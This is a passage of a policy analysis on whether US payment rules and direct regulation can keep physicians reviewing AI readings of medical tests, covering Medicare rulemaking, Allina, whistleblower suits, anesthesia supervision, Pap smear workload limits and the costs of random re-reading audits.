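| National coverage determination | CMS | A proposed decision, 30 days of comment and published reasons | The ECG rule |
| Manual or fact sheet | CMS | A new version, unless the change needs a regulation | The signature guidance |
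| Private contract | The insurer and the provider | New terms, or often just notice from the insurer | Priority Health's ECG policy |

CMS rewrites its payment regulations every year, and a new administration can quickly undo its predecessor's changes. For example, in 2020 CMS decided to abolish its list of operations that Medicare pays for only if the hospital admits the patient, and a year later it reversed itself. In November 2025 it decided again to phase out the list by 2028, starting with 285 mostly musculoskeletal procedures, according to *CMS Releases CY 2026 Hospital OPPS and Ambulatory Surgical Center Final Rule* (Franco, 2025).

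CMS has much less freedom when Congress has written the restriction. During the COVID-19 emergency, Medicare began paying for most kinds of telehealth visits with patients at home. The old limits are in the statute, so Congress has had to keep extending the exception. Congress missed a deadline during the fall 2025 government shutdown, and the exception lapsed for about six weeks until lawmakers restored it.

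### When a Medicare payment rule needs public comment

In *Azar v. Allina Health Services* (2019), the Supreme Court limited what CMS can do without public comment. The case concerned extra payments to hospitals that treat many poor patients. Medicare calculates these payments partly from a fraction:

Medicare fraction = days of care for Medicare patients on Supplemental Security Income ÷ days of care for all Medicare patients

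Supplemental Security Income is a federal benefit for people with very low incomes. The fractions that the government posted on a website in 2014 included patients in private Medicare Advantage plans. These patients tended to be wealthier, so counting them lowered the fraction. The change "dramatically—and retroactively—reduced payments", according to the opinion quoted in Hawkins (2019). The government estimated that $3 billion to $4 billion was at stake over nine years.

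The government argued that it had only interpreted the statute. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on federal rulemaking, agencies can issue interpretations and policy statements without taking comments. But the Medicare statute has its own comment requirement, which applies to any "statement of policy" that establishes or changes a "substantive legal standard" for benefits, payment or eligibility. The Court ruled 7–1 for the hospitals. According to Justia's *Azar v. Allina Health Services* (2019), the Court reasoned that a policy statement can never set a "substantive" standard in the general law's sense, so Congress must have meant something broader in the Medicare statute. The Court also reasoned that Congress could have referred to the general law's exemption if it had wanted to exempt interpretations and policy statements. It did not define what counts as a substantive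 legal standard.

CMS therefore cannot create a new physician requirement just by adding it to a manual. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), CMS's parent department, accepted in a legal opinion that *Allina* restricts enforcement based only on guidance that should have gone through public comment, but maintained that guidance closely tied to a statute or regulation can still support a case. The law firm K&L Gates went further in *HHS OGC Weighs in on Sub Regulatory Guidance in Advisory Opinion* (2020), writing that *Allina* had cast doubt on many common health care fraud claims.

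A False Claims Act case over an ECG that no physician read should survive *Allina*, because the statute itself defines physicians' services. A case against a physician who read the ECG but did not compare it with earlier ones would be weaker if the instruction to compare them appears only in the manual.

*Allina* can also protect an existing requirement. If CMS announced on its website that software could provide the supervision that a CMS regulation assigns to a physician, an opponent could sue on the ground that CMS had changed a payment standard without taking comments. But the Medicare statute exempts national coverage determinations from the provision the Court applied in *Allina*, so the ECG rule has only the shorter comment process in the table. A comment period also mostly delays a change that CMS is determined to make. Franco reports that in its 2026 hospital outpatient rule, the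 agency adopted most of what it had proposed.

### Direct rules under pressure

A state can make an exception to its rules for a single company, as Utah did for the AI prescription pilots. Since January 2026, a similar program in Texas has allowed companies to test AI under relaxed state rules for up to 36 months. Medicare has no equally quick way to make exceptions for ordinary claims, although the CMS Innovation Center can waive payment rules within its experiments.

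The federal government has also tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to draft a federal law overriding many of them. The order cannot itself repeal a state law, and Congress was still debating an override in the fall of 2026. Laws written specifically about AI, such as Illinois's, are the obvious targets. A medical licensing law that never mentions AI is probably safer, although it may be just as effective at keeping software from working alone.

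The Healthy Technology Act, a House bill that would let AI prescribe drugs, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee in January 2025. It will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced an earlier version in 2023 that never received a vote. Even if the bill passed, it would not change Medicare's definition of physicians' services, so a company could legally use AI to prescribe drugs and still be unable to bill Medicare for a physician's visit.

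### Who enforces the rule

Whistleblowers filed 1,297 False Claims Act suits in fiscal 2025, while the government opened 401 investigations, according to the Justice Department. Recoveries since 1986, when Congress increased the rewards for whistleblowers, exceed $85 billion.

State licensing boards depend heavily on complaints, but someone who reports a violation of a licensing law normally gets no share of the fine, and an employee who complains risks losing their job. Patients can sue for malpractice only if they suffer harm and can connect it to the missing review.

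The recovery figures do not show how well the Act enforces physician review. The Justice Department names managed care, prescription drugs and medically unnecessary care as its main health care successes in 2025, and cases about a physician's failure to read a test are at most a small part of these. Nearly a quarter of the year's $6.8 billion total is a drug-marketing verdict against Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Janssen that the government had not yet collected, as The Anti-Fraud Coalition points out.

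The constitutional challenge to whistleblower suits has advanced furthest in the case of Clarissa Zafirov, a Florida physician. In 2019 she sued her employer and related companies, alleging that they had submitted false diagnosis codes to get more money from Medicare. The defendants made three arguments under Article II of the Constitution, which concerns the president's powers:

- **Appointments Clause:** whistleblowers act as federal officers, so the president would have to appoint them.
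- **Take Care Clause:** the president has too little control over people who enforce federal law.
- **Vesting Clause:** the Constitution gives executive power to the president, and Congress cannot hand it to private citizens.

A Florida judge accepted the first argument in 2024 and dismissed the case, but the Eleventh Circuit reversed the dismissal on September 1, 2026. Under Supreme Court precedent, an officer must hold a continuing position and exercise significant authority. In the opinion, reproduced in Law.co's *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026), the judges compared a whistleblower to a surgeon in an 1879 case, whom the government paid for each pension applicant he examined. The surgeon was not an officer because his work was occasional and his pay depended on it. A whistleblower's role similarly lasts for one case and brings at most one payment. The court did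 not decide whether whistleblowers exercise significant authority, and it sent the other two arguments back to the trial judge.

Every federal appeals court to rule on such a challenge has rejected it, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026). The Third Circuit heard the same three arguments in the Janssen case in March 2026 but has since referred the dispute to mediation, so it may never rule. The challengers' best chance is probably the Supreme Court. Justice Thomas has written that there are substantial arguments against these suits, and Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett want the Court to consider the question in a suitable case.

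Whistleblowers are also not fully independent of the government, however many there are, because it can ask a court to dismiss their suits. The Justice Department did this with the suit over Pfizer's vaccine trials, partly because the suit conflicted with federal health policy. Judge Willett and his colleagues upheld the dismissal in November 2026. The Supreme Court has told judges to grant such requests in all but the most exceptional cases. An administration that wanted AI to work with less supervision could therefore ask a court to end a suit over missing physician reviews. It would have to do this case by case, and would give up money the government might recover.

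### Mitchell Katz and New York's rules

At a forum on March 25, 2026, Mitchell Katz, head of New York City's public hospital system, said AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" at once if hospitals were "ready to do the regulatory challenge". Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace* describes a plan for AI to read mammograms and X-rays first and for radiologists to check only the abnormal ones. Katz asked the other hospital chiefs on the panel why they should not press New York to change its rules so that AI could read images "without a radiologist".

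Katz named state rules, not the loss of interpretation fees, as the obstacle. That makes sense for a public hospital. A system that treats many uninsured and Medicaid patients collects little for many of its readings, and one that receives a fixed sum per patient collects nothing extra when a radiologist reads a scan. Dropping the radiologist loses such a system little revenue and saves the cost of the radiologist's time, so a condition of payment gives it little reason to keep the radiologist involved. Only direct regulation, liability and its doctors' own judgment could do that.

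However, changing New York's rules would not be enough to let software read mammograms alone. The federal Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 requires a qualified physician to interpret them, whoever pays. Medicare's statute also defines a screening mammogram as including a physician's interpretation. And the hospital would need software that the FDA had authorized to work alone.

David Lubarsky, who runs the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, told the forum that when the AI there finds no cancer in a woman who isn't at high risk, it is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. That error rate is low partly because cancer is rare. If 50 of every 10,000 women screened have it, software that cleared everyone would be wrong 50 times. Missing only three would mean the AI finds about 94% of the cancers. That would be a very good result, but a hospital executive's remark is weak evidence for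 it.

Mohammed Suhail, a San Diego radiologist, overstated the danger when he replied that any attempt at AI-only readings would immediately lead to patients' deaths. IDx-DR has been used to examine retinas without a physician since 2018, and since 2022 the European Union has allowed Oxipit to sell software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist.

AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reports a better argument against Katz's plan, made in April by Jack Brunner, the radiology director of Los Angeles County's public health system. The county system's income is largely fixed, so AI could help its finances only by cutting costs, and radiology labor is less than 1% of its $9.2 billion budget. Replacing every radiologist would save less than $92 million a year, against a projected deficit of $1.2 billion. Brunner is right that this would not rescue the system, but a hospital chief could still want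 the money. Brunner also expected lawyers, legislators and lobbyists to resist any change in the rules.

### What the public sees and what the rule is for

Katz's remarks drew a public response within days because anyone can understand a proposal to let AI read mammograms alone. Proposals to change payment rules attract much less attention. CMS publishes them in documents that can exceed a thousand pages, and the commenters are mostly people whose income depends on the result. Insurance and private payment contracts are even less visible, since a patient has no practical way to find out whether a hospital's malpractice policy requires a physician to review scans.

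Low visibility can protect a rule from political attack, but it also means that few patients will object if CMS repeals it.

CMS relies on other rules for safety when it relaxes a payment rule. According to Franco, when CMS abolished the list of operations that require hospital admission, it argued that physicians' judgment, licensing, accreditation, its own conditions of participation, malpractice law and quality monitoring would protect patients. It could make much the same argument for dropping the requirement that a physician read an ECG. The argument would be weaker if Congress or the states had relaxed their licensing rules by then.

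The distinction is not absolute. Requirements that a physician be present during a risky test are clearly partly about safety, even though CMS enforces them by withholding payment. A direct rule can also serve mainly to protect a profession.

### Nurse anesthetists and the state opt-out

Medicare's hospital standards require a physician to supervise nurse anesthetists, who are nurses with graduate training in giving anesthesia. The supervisor can be the surgeon, who may have little training in anesthesia and is busy operating. The rule is a condition for participating in Medicare, not a condition of payment.

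In 1997 the agency that ran Medicare proposed leaving the matter to state law. It published a final rule to that effect in January 2001, two days before President Clinton left office. Anesthesiologists fought the change, and the Bush administration suspended the rule before it took effect. In November 2001 the administration kept the requirement but let governors opt out by letter after consulting their state's boards of medicine and nursing. Iowa opted out that December. Twenty-five states had done so by 2025, a few of them only for certain small or rural hospitals.

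*No Harm Found When Nurse Anesthetists Work Without Supervision by Physicians* (Dulisse and Cromwell, 2010) examined about 481,000 Medicare hospital stays from 1999 to 2005, by which time 14 states had opted out of Medicare's physician supervision rule. It found no increase in deaths or complications from opting out. The nurse anesthetists' professional association paid for the study. The American Society of Anesthesiologists objected that the researchers had relied on billing codes, which do not reliably show who was in the operating room. This is a serious weakness because hospitals may bill a case as the nurse's alone even when an anesthesiologist helped.

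Anesthesiologists often cite *Anesthesiologist Direction and Patient Outcomes* (2000), in which Silber and colleagues studied 217,440 Medicare patients in Pennsylvania. They found 2.5 more deaths per 1,000 patients when no anesthesiologist had directed the care. But they did not compare supervised nurses with unsupervised ones, since another physician may have supervised the nurses when no anesthesiologist did. For that reason, Medicare officials declined to rely on the study. Lewis and colleagues (2014) reviewed the research for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, in *Physician Anaesthetists Versus Non-physician Providers of Anaesthesia for Surgical Patients*. They found no randomized trials and could not say which arrangement was safer.

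The opt-outs may also have changed little inside hospitals, because state law, a hospital's own bylaws or a surgeon's preference can keep a physician involved after the governor has sent the letter. If so, the finding of no harm is weak evidence of what happens when supervision actually ends.

Anesthesiologists also have a financial reason to stay involved. Medicare pays about the same total whether a nurse anesthetist works alone or under an anesthesiologist's direction. When an anesthesiologist directs, each receives half. An anesthesiologist who directs four cases at once, the maximum allowed, can therefore earn twice the fee for personally handling one. The opt-out did not affect the payment for directing, which requires the anesthesiologist to perform a list of tasks, such as examining the patient beforehand and taking part in the most demanding stages.

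An anesthesiologist covering several operations at once resembles a physician overseeing several AI systems. *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (Burns et al., 2022) examined about 579,000 operations at 23 hospitals. After adjustment for risk, 5.1% of patients died or had a major complication when the anesthesiologist covered between one and two operations at a time, compared with 5.8% when the anesthesiologist covered between three and four. The study was observational, so differences between busy and quiet days could explain part of the gap.

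The opt-out is a poor guide to AI. When a hospital removes the supervising physician, a licensed nurse still watches the patient, can respond to an emergency and can lose the license for carelessness, whereas removing the physician from an AI reading may leave nobody to examine the case. Nurses' mistakes are also largely independent of one another, while one software fault can affect every hospital that uses the product. The opt-out is more useful as a way to test a rule change. Because states acted at different times, researchers could compare them, which would have been impossible if Medicare had dropped the requirement everywhere in 2001.

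### Supervision by live video

Medicare's direct supervision requirement once meant that the physician had to be in the office suite. In March 2020 CMS allowed physicians to supervise by live video, to limit infections during the pandemic. It extended this permission repeatedly and made it permanent for most services from January 2026. Audio-only calls do not count. Sidley's *CMS Finalizes Key Medicare Reimbursement Policies* notes that the old rule still applies to certain surgical services. The requirement was in a CMS regulation, so the agency could change it without a new law.

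CMS now lets physicians supervise by video instead of from the office suite, but they must still be immediately available. A physician on video could cover several clinics in the same afternoon, while one in the office suite can supervise only what happens there. The availability requirement sets only a vague limit on this.

AI oversight could loosen in the same way. A payer might first let a physician oversee software remotely, then let the physician cover more of its cases at once, and eventually require only that someone be available if the software flags a case for help. The claim would still name a physician at each step. The comparison has limits because video supervision applies to staff who are with the patient, running a test or treatment, and CMS still required a separate reading of the result. The change also applied nationwide, so researchers have no states under the old rule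 to use for comparison.

### Are payment rules sturdier?

The first argument for payment rules is that they give providers a financial reason to comply. A provider must meet a rule's conditions every time it sends a bill, and a false bill can cost it far more than the fee. Contractors, prosecutors and whistleblowers also have reasons to look for violations. The people whose work the rule requires earn money from it, so they will defend it. Patients and taxpayers, who might save a few dollars each if it were repealed, have much less reason to organize.

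But payment rules don't reach anyone who pays cash, as Doctronic's customers do in Utah, or hospitals with fixed budgets. Where the rules do apply, CMS can rewrite many of them each year, and its November 2026 roadmap favors more autonomy for AI. When CMS rewrites a rule, perhaps nobody will defend it as a protection for patients, because officials adopted it to control spending. A government can also use its money to remove a safeguard, as the Defense Department tried to do in its dispute with Anthropic.

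The history of these rules partly supports both sides. Anesthesiologists stopped Medicare from dropping supervision nationally but could not stop half the states from opting out. The ECG requirement, which is backed by statute and carries a fee, has lasted for decades. Physicians did not similarly oppose video supervision, which let them keep supervising without being in the building. Professionals defend their fees more reliably than the work those fees pay for, so a payment rule preserves a physician's role better than it preserves careful checking.

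For tests that Medicare buys one at a time, a physician requirement based in statute will probably outlast many state rules about AI. Removing it would take an act of Congress, while a state can waive its own rules for one company within months. For care sold for cash or under a fixed budget, direct regulation applies but payment rules do not.

### Do the rules protect patients or incomes?

Economists have long accused the professions of using licensing to limit competition. Milton Friedman made the argument about physicians in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). Related work provides good evidence for it. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner and colleagues, 2016) compared states with different rules for nurse practitioners. Stricter rules raised the price of a child's routine checkup by 3% to 16%, with no detectable benefit in infant mortality or malpractice premiums. Those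 are crude measures of a checkup's quality, but they do not support the claim that the stricter rules made children safer.

The same suspicion applies to physicians who defend their role in reading images. For example, radiologists' objections to Medicare's 1995 rule on emergency X-rays also protected their fees. After Katz's remarks, Doctors Council (2026), the union for physicians in the New York system, called on the system's leaders to "value healers over algorithms". It said it welcomed technology that strengthens physicians' expertise but not technology that replaces it.

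The most substantial reply is about responsibility. In *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, Seth argues that a radiologist weighs a finding against the patient's history and takes responsibility for the conclusion. If no radiologist is involved, the hospital, provider and vendor may blame one another, and vendors already disclaim responsibility for diagnoses. Seth adds that replacing radiologists would save little, because their salaries are less than 1% of hospital operating costs. Seth is a radiologist and works for Rad AI, which sells software to radiologists, so both jobs depend on radiologists continuing to read scans.

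The argument about responsibility describes the present accurately, but it does not require a physician to read every scan. A vendor could accept liability by contract, as the maker of IDx-DR has, or a legislature could assign it. The salary figure is also a weak defense of the physician requirement. It shows that a hospital would not save much, but an unnecessary review still wastes the radiologist's time, especially when, as Seth points out, the country is short of radiologists.

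The physicians can have a financial motive and still be right, and Katz has one too, since his hospitals would save the money. The review is worth its fee if it catches enough errors. Physicians who say they are protecting patients could make a much stronger case by letting payers measure how many errors they catch.

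## Writing a payment rule that keeps a real check

A payer that wants human review to continue even when AI is cheap has to decide which cases need a person, what that person must do, how a provider proves it was done, who pays, and when the requirement can end. US laboratories that read cervical smears have worked under rules covering most of these choices for more than thirty years.

### The daily limit on cervical smears

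A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a sample of cells that a laboratory examines for cancer and changes that can lead to it. Cytotechnologists, who are trained readers but not physicians, usually look at the slides first. Most slides are normal, so a hurried reader can work for a long time before anyone notices a mistake. Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, recalls that in November 1987 the Wall Street Journal described "Pap mills" whose readers had an incentive to rush. Some laboratories paid readers by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day.

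Within a year, Congress passed the *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988*, which ordered the health department to cap the slides one person may read in 24 hours and to require records, re-reading and inspections. This is direct regulation, since a laboratory needs a certificate to accept specimens, but Medicare payment rules help enforce it. According to CDC's *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*, inspections also decide whether a laboratory may take part in Medicare, and officials can suspend its Medicare payments for Pap tests.

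The current regulation in the eCFR has these main parts:

- **Volume:** nobody may read more than 100 slides in 24 hours, counting every laboratory where they work, or read those 100 in less than eight hours. Someone who reads for four hours may examine 50.
- **Personal limits:** a supervisor sets each reader's own maximum from their measured performance and reassesses it at least every six months.
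- **Re-reading:** a qualified reviewer examines slides from at least 10% of the cases that cytotechnologists called negative, before the laboratory reports them. The sample includes random cases and patients at high risk.
- **Abnormal slides:** a supervisor confirms the finding and signs the report.
- **Records:** the laboratory logs each person's slides and hours every day.

A reader at the limit has an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. Under the regulation, the limit also "must not be employed as an individual's performance target". Ann Moriarty, a pathologist who chaired the College of American Pathologists' cytopathology committee, told Paxton that the original numbers had no scientific backing.

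### How regulators fitted in automated screening

In 2003 the FDA approved a device that picks out parts of a slide for the reader to examine, with a limit of 200 slides a day. A rival device followed about five years later with a limit of 170. Laboratories and inspectors disagreed about how to count slides until July 2010, when the FDA clarified that a slide counts as half if the reader examines only the selected parts, and as one and a half if the reader also examines the whole slide.

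Suppose a reader handles 100 slides and examines 20 of them in full. The count is 80 × 0.5 + 20 × 1.5, or 70. The drawback is that a reader who doubts a slide and examines it in full uses three times as much of the daily allowance on it. Some pathologists argued that such a slide should count as one. A payer that adapts the formula to AI should make sure the limit still lets reviewers take a second look when they have doubts.

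Newer software shows the reader even less of the slide. FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* describes an AI that analyzes an image of up to 100,000 cells and displays a gallery of the most relevant ones, with 30 main images. The reader must look through the entire gallery before reaching a conclusion, and must examine the glass slide under a microscope if unsure. The maker, Hologic (2024), tells laboratories to set an individual workload limit for each user. Hologic's *Genius® Digital Diagnostics System* counts an AI-guided review as half a slide and cites studies in which reviews took about half as long. Hologic chose which studies to cite, but if their times are typical, readers are under about as much pressure as before.

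States can set stricter limits. California had a limit of 80 slides in 2010, and in August New York State's public health laboratory proposed revised standards with a limit of 80 gynecologic slides a day (Wadsworth Center, 2026).

### Did the smear rules work?

Moriarty considers the workload limits a main reason that quality has risen since 1988, and thinks they did far more good than the proficiency tests that readers must also take. This is an expert's opinion, and laboratories also adopted better slide preparation and tests for the virus that causes cervical cancer over the same period, which may explain some of the improvement. Paxton also reports studies in which readers missed more abnormalities as their workload rose. Those studies support having a limit, but they don't show that it should be 100.

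Federal officials closed ten cytology laboratories between 1992 and 1994, less than 1% of the total, so the rules gave them a way to stop the worst ones. Routine compliance was weaker. Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspected laboratories, said he had never seen one that had caught its own reader exceeding the limit; he found the breaches himself with a calculator. He also estimated that 95% to 99% of cytotechnologists had the maximum as their personal limit, which suggests that supervisors rarely used the performance data to lower it. In *Automated Cytology Workload*, Gill (2012) told a federal advisory committee that almost any lower limit would be an improvement, but that changing the numbers would not be enough.

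Re-reading gives a laboratory something a volume limit cannot, an estimate of how many abnormal slides its readers miss:

Miss rate = missed cases ÷ (missed cases + cases found at first reading)

In CDC's example, a laboratory finds 20 abnormal slides among 1,000, and re-reading the other 980 turns up five more. The laboratory therefore missed 5 of 25 abnormal slides, a miss rate of 20%. CDC puts the lowest achievable rate for manual reading at about 5% and considers anything above 20% a possible sign of trouble. Only a random sample gives a valid rate, because a sample of high-risk patients contains more abnormal slides than usual. A random 10% of the 980 negatives would contain, on average, 0.5 missed cases, so a small laboratory would have to combine many months of results to estimate its readers' miss rate.

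### Which cases need a person, and what the person must do

The smear rules put the most human effort where a mistake is most serious or most likely. A supervisor confirms every abnormal slide, while only a sample of negatives is rechecked. A payer could require a person to review every AI reading that would lead to surgery or a refusal of care, and every case in which the software reports low confidence. It should also require review of a random sample of the rest. If reviewers saw only the cases the software flagged, they would miss the errors it makes with high confidence.

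The rule should require an act that leaves evidence. "A physician must review the result" can be met with a signature alone. A better version would require the physician to open the images and any earlier results, record a finding, and only then see the software's answer and accept or reject it. The order matters because, in experiments, people who saw a wrong suggestion often adopted it. This review takes longer, so a payer would probably reserve it for the riskiest cases and the random sample.

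### What a 5% random re-read costs and finds

Suppose an AI reads 10,000 images a month and a physician re-reads a random 5% without seeing the AI's answer. At three minutes each, the 500 re-reads take 25 hours. At $200 an hour, they cost $5,000, or 50 cents per AI reading. The table shows what to expect if the physician recognizes 80% of the errors in the sample.

| AI's error rate | Errors among 10,000 readings | Errors in the sample | Errors the re-reader finds | Chance that the sample has no errors |
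|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 61% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 2.5 | 2 | 8% |
| 1% | 100 | 5 | 4 | 0.7% |
| 2% | 200 | 10 | 8 | Under 0.1% |

At a 1% error rate, the re-read leaves at least 95 of the 100 errors uncorrected, so it is a poor safeguard and is useful mainly for measuring the software's error rate. One month gives only a rough measurement. If the re-reader finds five errors in 500, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%. A year at the same rate would produce 60 errors in 6,000 and narrow the range to about 0.8% to 1.3%. If the sample normally contained five errors a month, an alarm set at ten would go off by chance in about 3% of months. It would detect a doubling of the error rate in only about half of the months.

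Re-reading everything would cost $100,000 a month, or $10 per reading, which is more than Medicare's $8.35 fee for a signed ECG reading. A focused sample is a cheaper way to catch errors. If the AI made 100 errors and half of them were among the 5% of cases in which it was least confident, re-reading those 500 cases would cost another $5,000 and expose about 40 errors, since the re-reader recognizes 80% of the errors she sees. A payer that can afford both the random and the focused sample should buy both, but calculate the error rate only from the random one.

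### Comparing the tools

The costs below assume the same three-minute review and $200 hourly rate. The failures are predictions, based partly on what happened with smears.

| Tool | Cost | Failure to expect | How it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for review time separately | $10 per reviewed case | Reviewers stretch the time, or leave a case open without reading it | Review times cluster at the billable minimum, and longer reviews correct no more errors |
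| Limit on volume | $16 per case at 100 cases in eight hours | The limit becomes a quota, or a reviewer works under a second login | Daily counts bunch just below the limit |
| Planted errors | $400 to have one reviewer read 40 planted cases, plus the cost of preparing them | The planted cases are too easy, or reviewers recognize them | Reviewers do well on planted cases, but re-reading still finds many misses |
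| Random re-reading | 50 cents per AI reading at 5% | The re-reader copies the first answer, or the provider chooses the sample | Disagreements almost disappear, while later diagnoses contradict the readings |
| Staged release from review | $10 per case at first, 50 cents once only a 5% sample remains | The early cases are easier than the later ones, or the software changes | The error rate in the sample rises after release |
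| Insurance conditional on audit | The audit plus the premium | The insurer files the audit without acting on it | Providers with bad results pay the same premium as those with good ones |

Planted errors and random re-reading work best together, since planted errors test the reviewer and re-reading tests the final answers. Moriarty complains that proficiency tests for smear readers use slides on which nearly all experts agree. The tests therefore do little to identify people who struggle with ordinary work, and readers have mostly become better at taking them. To avoid these problems, a payer should plant difficult cases without notice.

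A volume limit is the easiest of these to enforce, because a computer can count cases and hours as they happen. It prevents the most extreme haste but cannot make reviewers attentive. Paying reviewers separately for their time is the weakest tool on its own, but it removes their financial reason to hurry, so it makes sense alongside a test of results.

### Who should pay for the check

If the provider pays for the audit and chooses the re-reader, it has a reason to choose someone who rarely disagrees. The payer can avoid this by drawing the sample itself and paying an outside physician to re-read it. If the payer bought 10,000 unsigned readings at an assumed $1 each and spent $5,000 on re-reading, it would pay $15,000 in total, less than the $83,500 it would pay for the same number of signed ECG readings.

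Current proposals on paying for clinical AI focus on the software's price and the clinician's role. In July 2026, the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) proposed paying clinicians for oversight and quality assurance of AI as they do less of the work themselves. The proposal would set prices high enough at first to encourage adoption, lower them as costs fall, and withhold part of the payment until results are in. One clinician at the workshop behind the proposal complained that assistive AI "just ends up dropping more work on clinicians", who could use the time for a visit they can bill. This is a good argument for paying for review, since a clinician who loses money on it will keep it short. Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) also warns that software that saves labor in one place can create unpaid review elsewhere.

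In its October 2026 report, *Driving Adoption of High-Value AI in Healthcare*, PHTI warns that AI will make US health care more expensive unless government and industry intervene. Owens (2026), in *The barriers to realizing AI's promise in health care*, reports PHTI's findings that a fee for each use would probably increase spending sharply and that no single payment model suits every kind of AI. PHTI favors outcome-based payment where practical. In one of its examples, described in *PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste* (Pennic, 2026), doctors who began using AI to write their notes billed for more complex visits, worth an average of $1,004 more per doctor each month. A payer that added a fee for every AI review could expect a similar increase in the number of reviews. PHTI also considers standards for monitoring AI after its release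 underdeveloped, so purchasers cannot tell what works. Random re-reading would provide some evidence of what does.

The American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Radiology Business Management Association (RBMA) both told the federal health department, in separate comments, that AI raises radiologists' costs, according to a summary by the law firm Reed Smith. ACR warned that creating a billing code for every AI product could cause "substantial fragmentation" of the imaging codes, and asked for Medicare policies that recognize physicians' activities. RBMA wants permanent add-on payments or new relative value units for AI that demonstrably improves diagnosis, lowers later costs or helps patients. It also wants payers to treat the software as augmenting physicians' work instead of replacing it. The lawyer who wrote the summary helped draft RBMA's comments.

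RBMA is right to tie the money to demonstrated improvement. But a permanent payment is hard to justify for software whose price may fall. Medicare's seventeen years of extra payments for mammography software are a reason to set an end date. PHTI's falling prices are better for the payer, if the payer funds auditing separately. Otherwise the provider is likely to cut the audit when the price falls.

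### When to lift the requirement

A payer should write the conditions for ending review into the rule from the start, as Utah did when it set numbers of patients for each stage of Nolla's acne pilot. The target error rate determines how many cases the payer needs to have re-read. If re-readers find no errors in 3,000 random cases, and would have recognized any, the payer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. At 500 re-reads a month, that takes six months. However, software with a true rate of 0.05%, which meets that target, would make at least one error in 3,000 cases about 78% of the time. A rule that allowed no errors would usually reject it, so it is better to use a larger sample and allow a few errors.

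PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) suggests safety thresholds that tighten if harm increases and become more targeted as evidence accumulates. It also suggests letting developers update a model without new approval if the new version follows principles that an evaluator has already tested. That would avoid long delays, but an update can introduce new errors. A payer could accept the update and temporarily raise the random sample from 5% to, say, 20%, at a cost of $2 per reading.

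### Where the AI does better alone

The best reason to drop human review is that it can make results worse. Let e be the software's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and h the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly changes. Review reduces errors only if:

e × c > (1 − e) × h

If the software is wrong in 0.5% of cases and the reviewer corrects 60% of those errors, review reduces total errors only if the reviewer changes fewer than about 3 in every 1,000 correct answers to wrong ones. If the software's error rate falls to 0.1% and the reviewer still corrects 60% of errors, that limit drops to about 6 in 10,000. Few people are that consistent, so a reviewer who once reduced errors can start adding them as the software improves. Some errors are much more dangerous than others, and a payer should give those more weight when judging whether review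 helps.

Human review also limits how many patients a service can treat. PHTI notes that only about one in four American adults with high blood pressure has it under control, and argues that AI should be compared with the care people actually get, which for some is none. It considers it impossible at scale for humans to review every message from a mental health chatbot. Developers and investors, who would profit from less review, took part in PHTI's workshops. The argument is still sound for patients who would otherwise go untreated, but it is much weaker for a hospital that already has a physician available to read the scan.

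Patients may still want a person involved. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which patients were more open to AI making decisions about their care than providers assumed, but their openness depended on human oversight. A payer can respect that preference by telling patients when no physician will see their case and letting them ask for one. The payer should also keep the random re-read after it drops routine review, because a software fault could affect thousands of patients before any of them complained.
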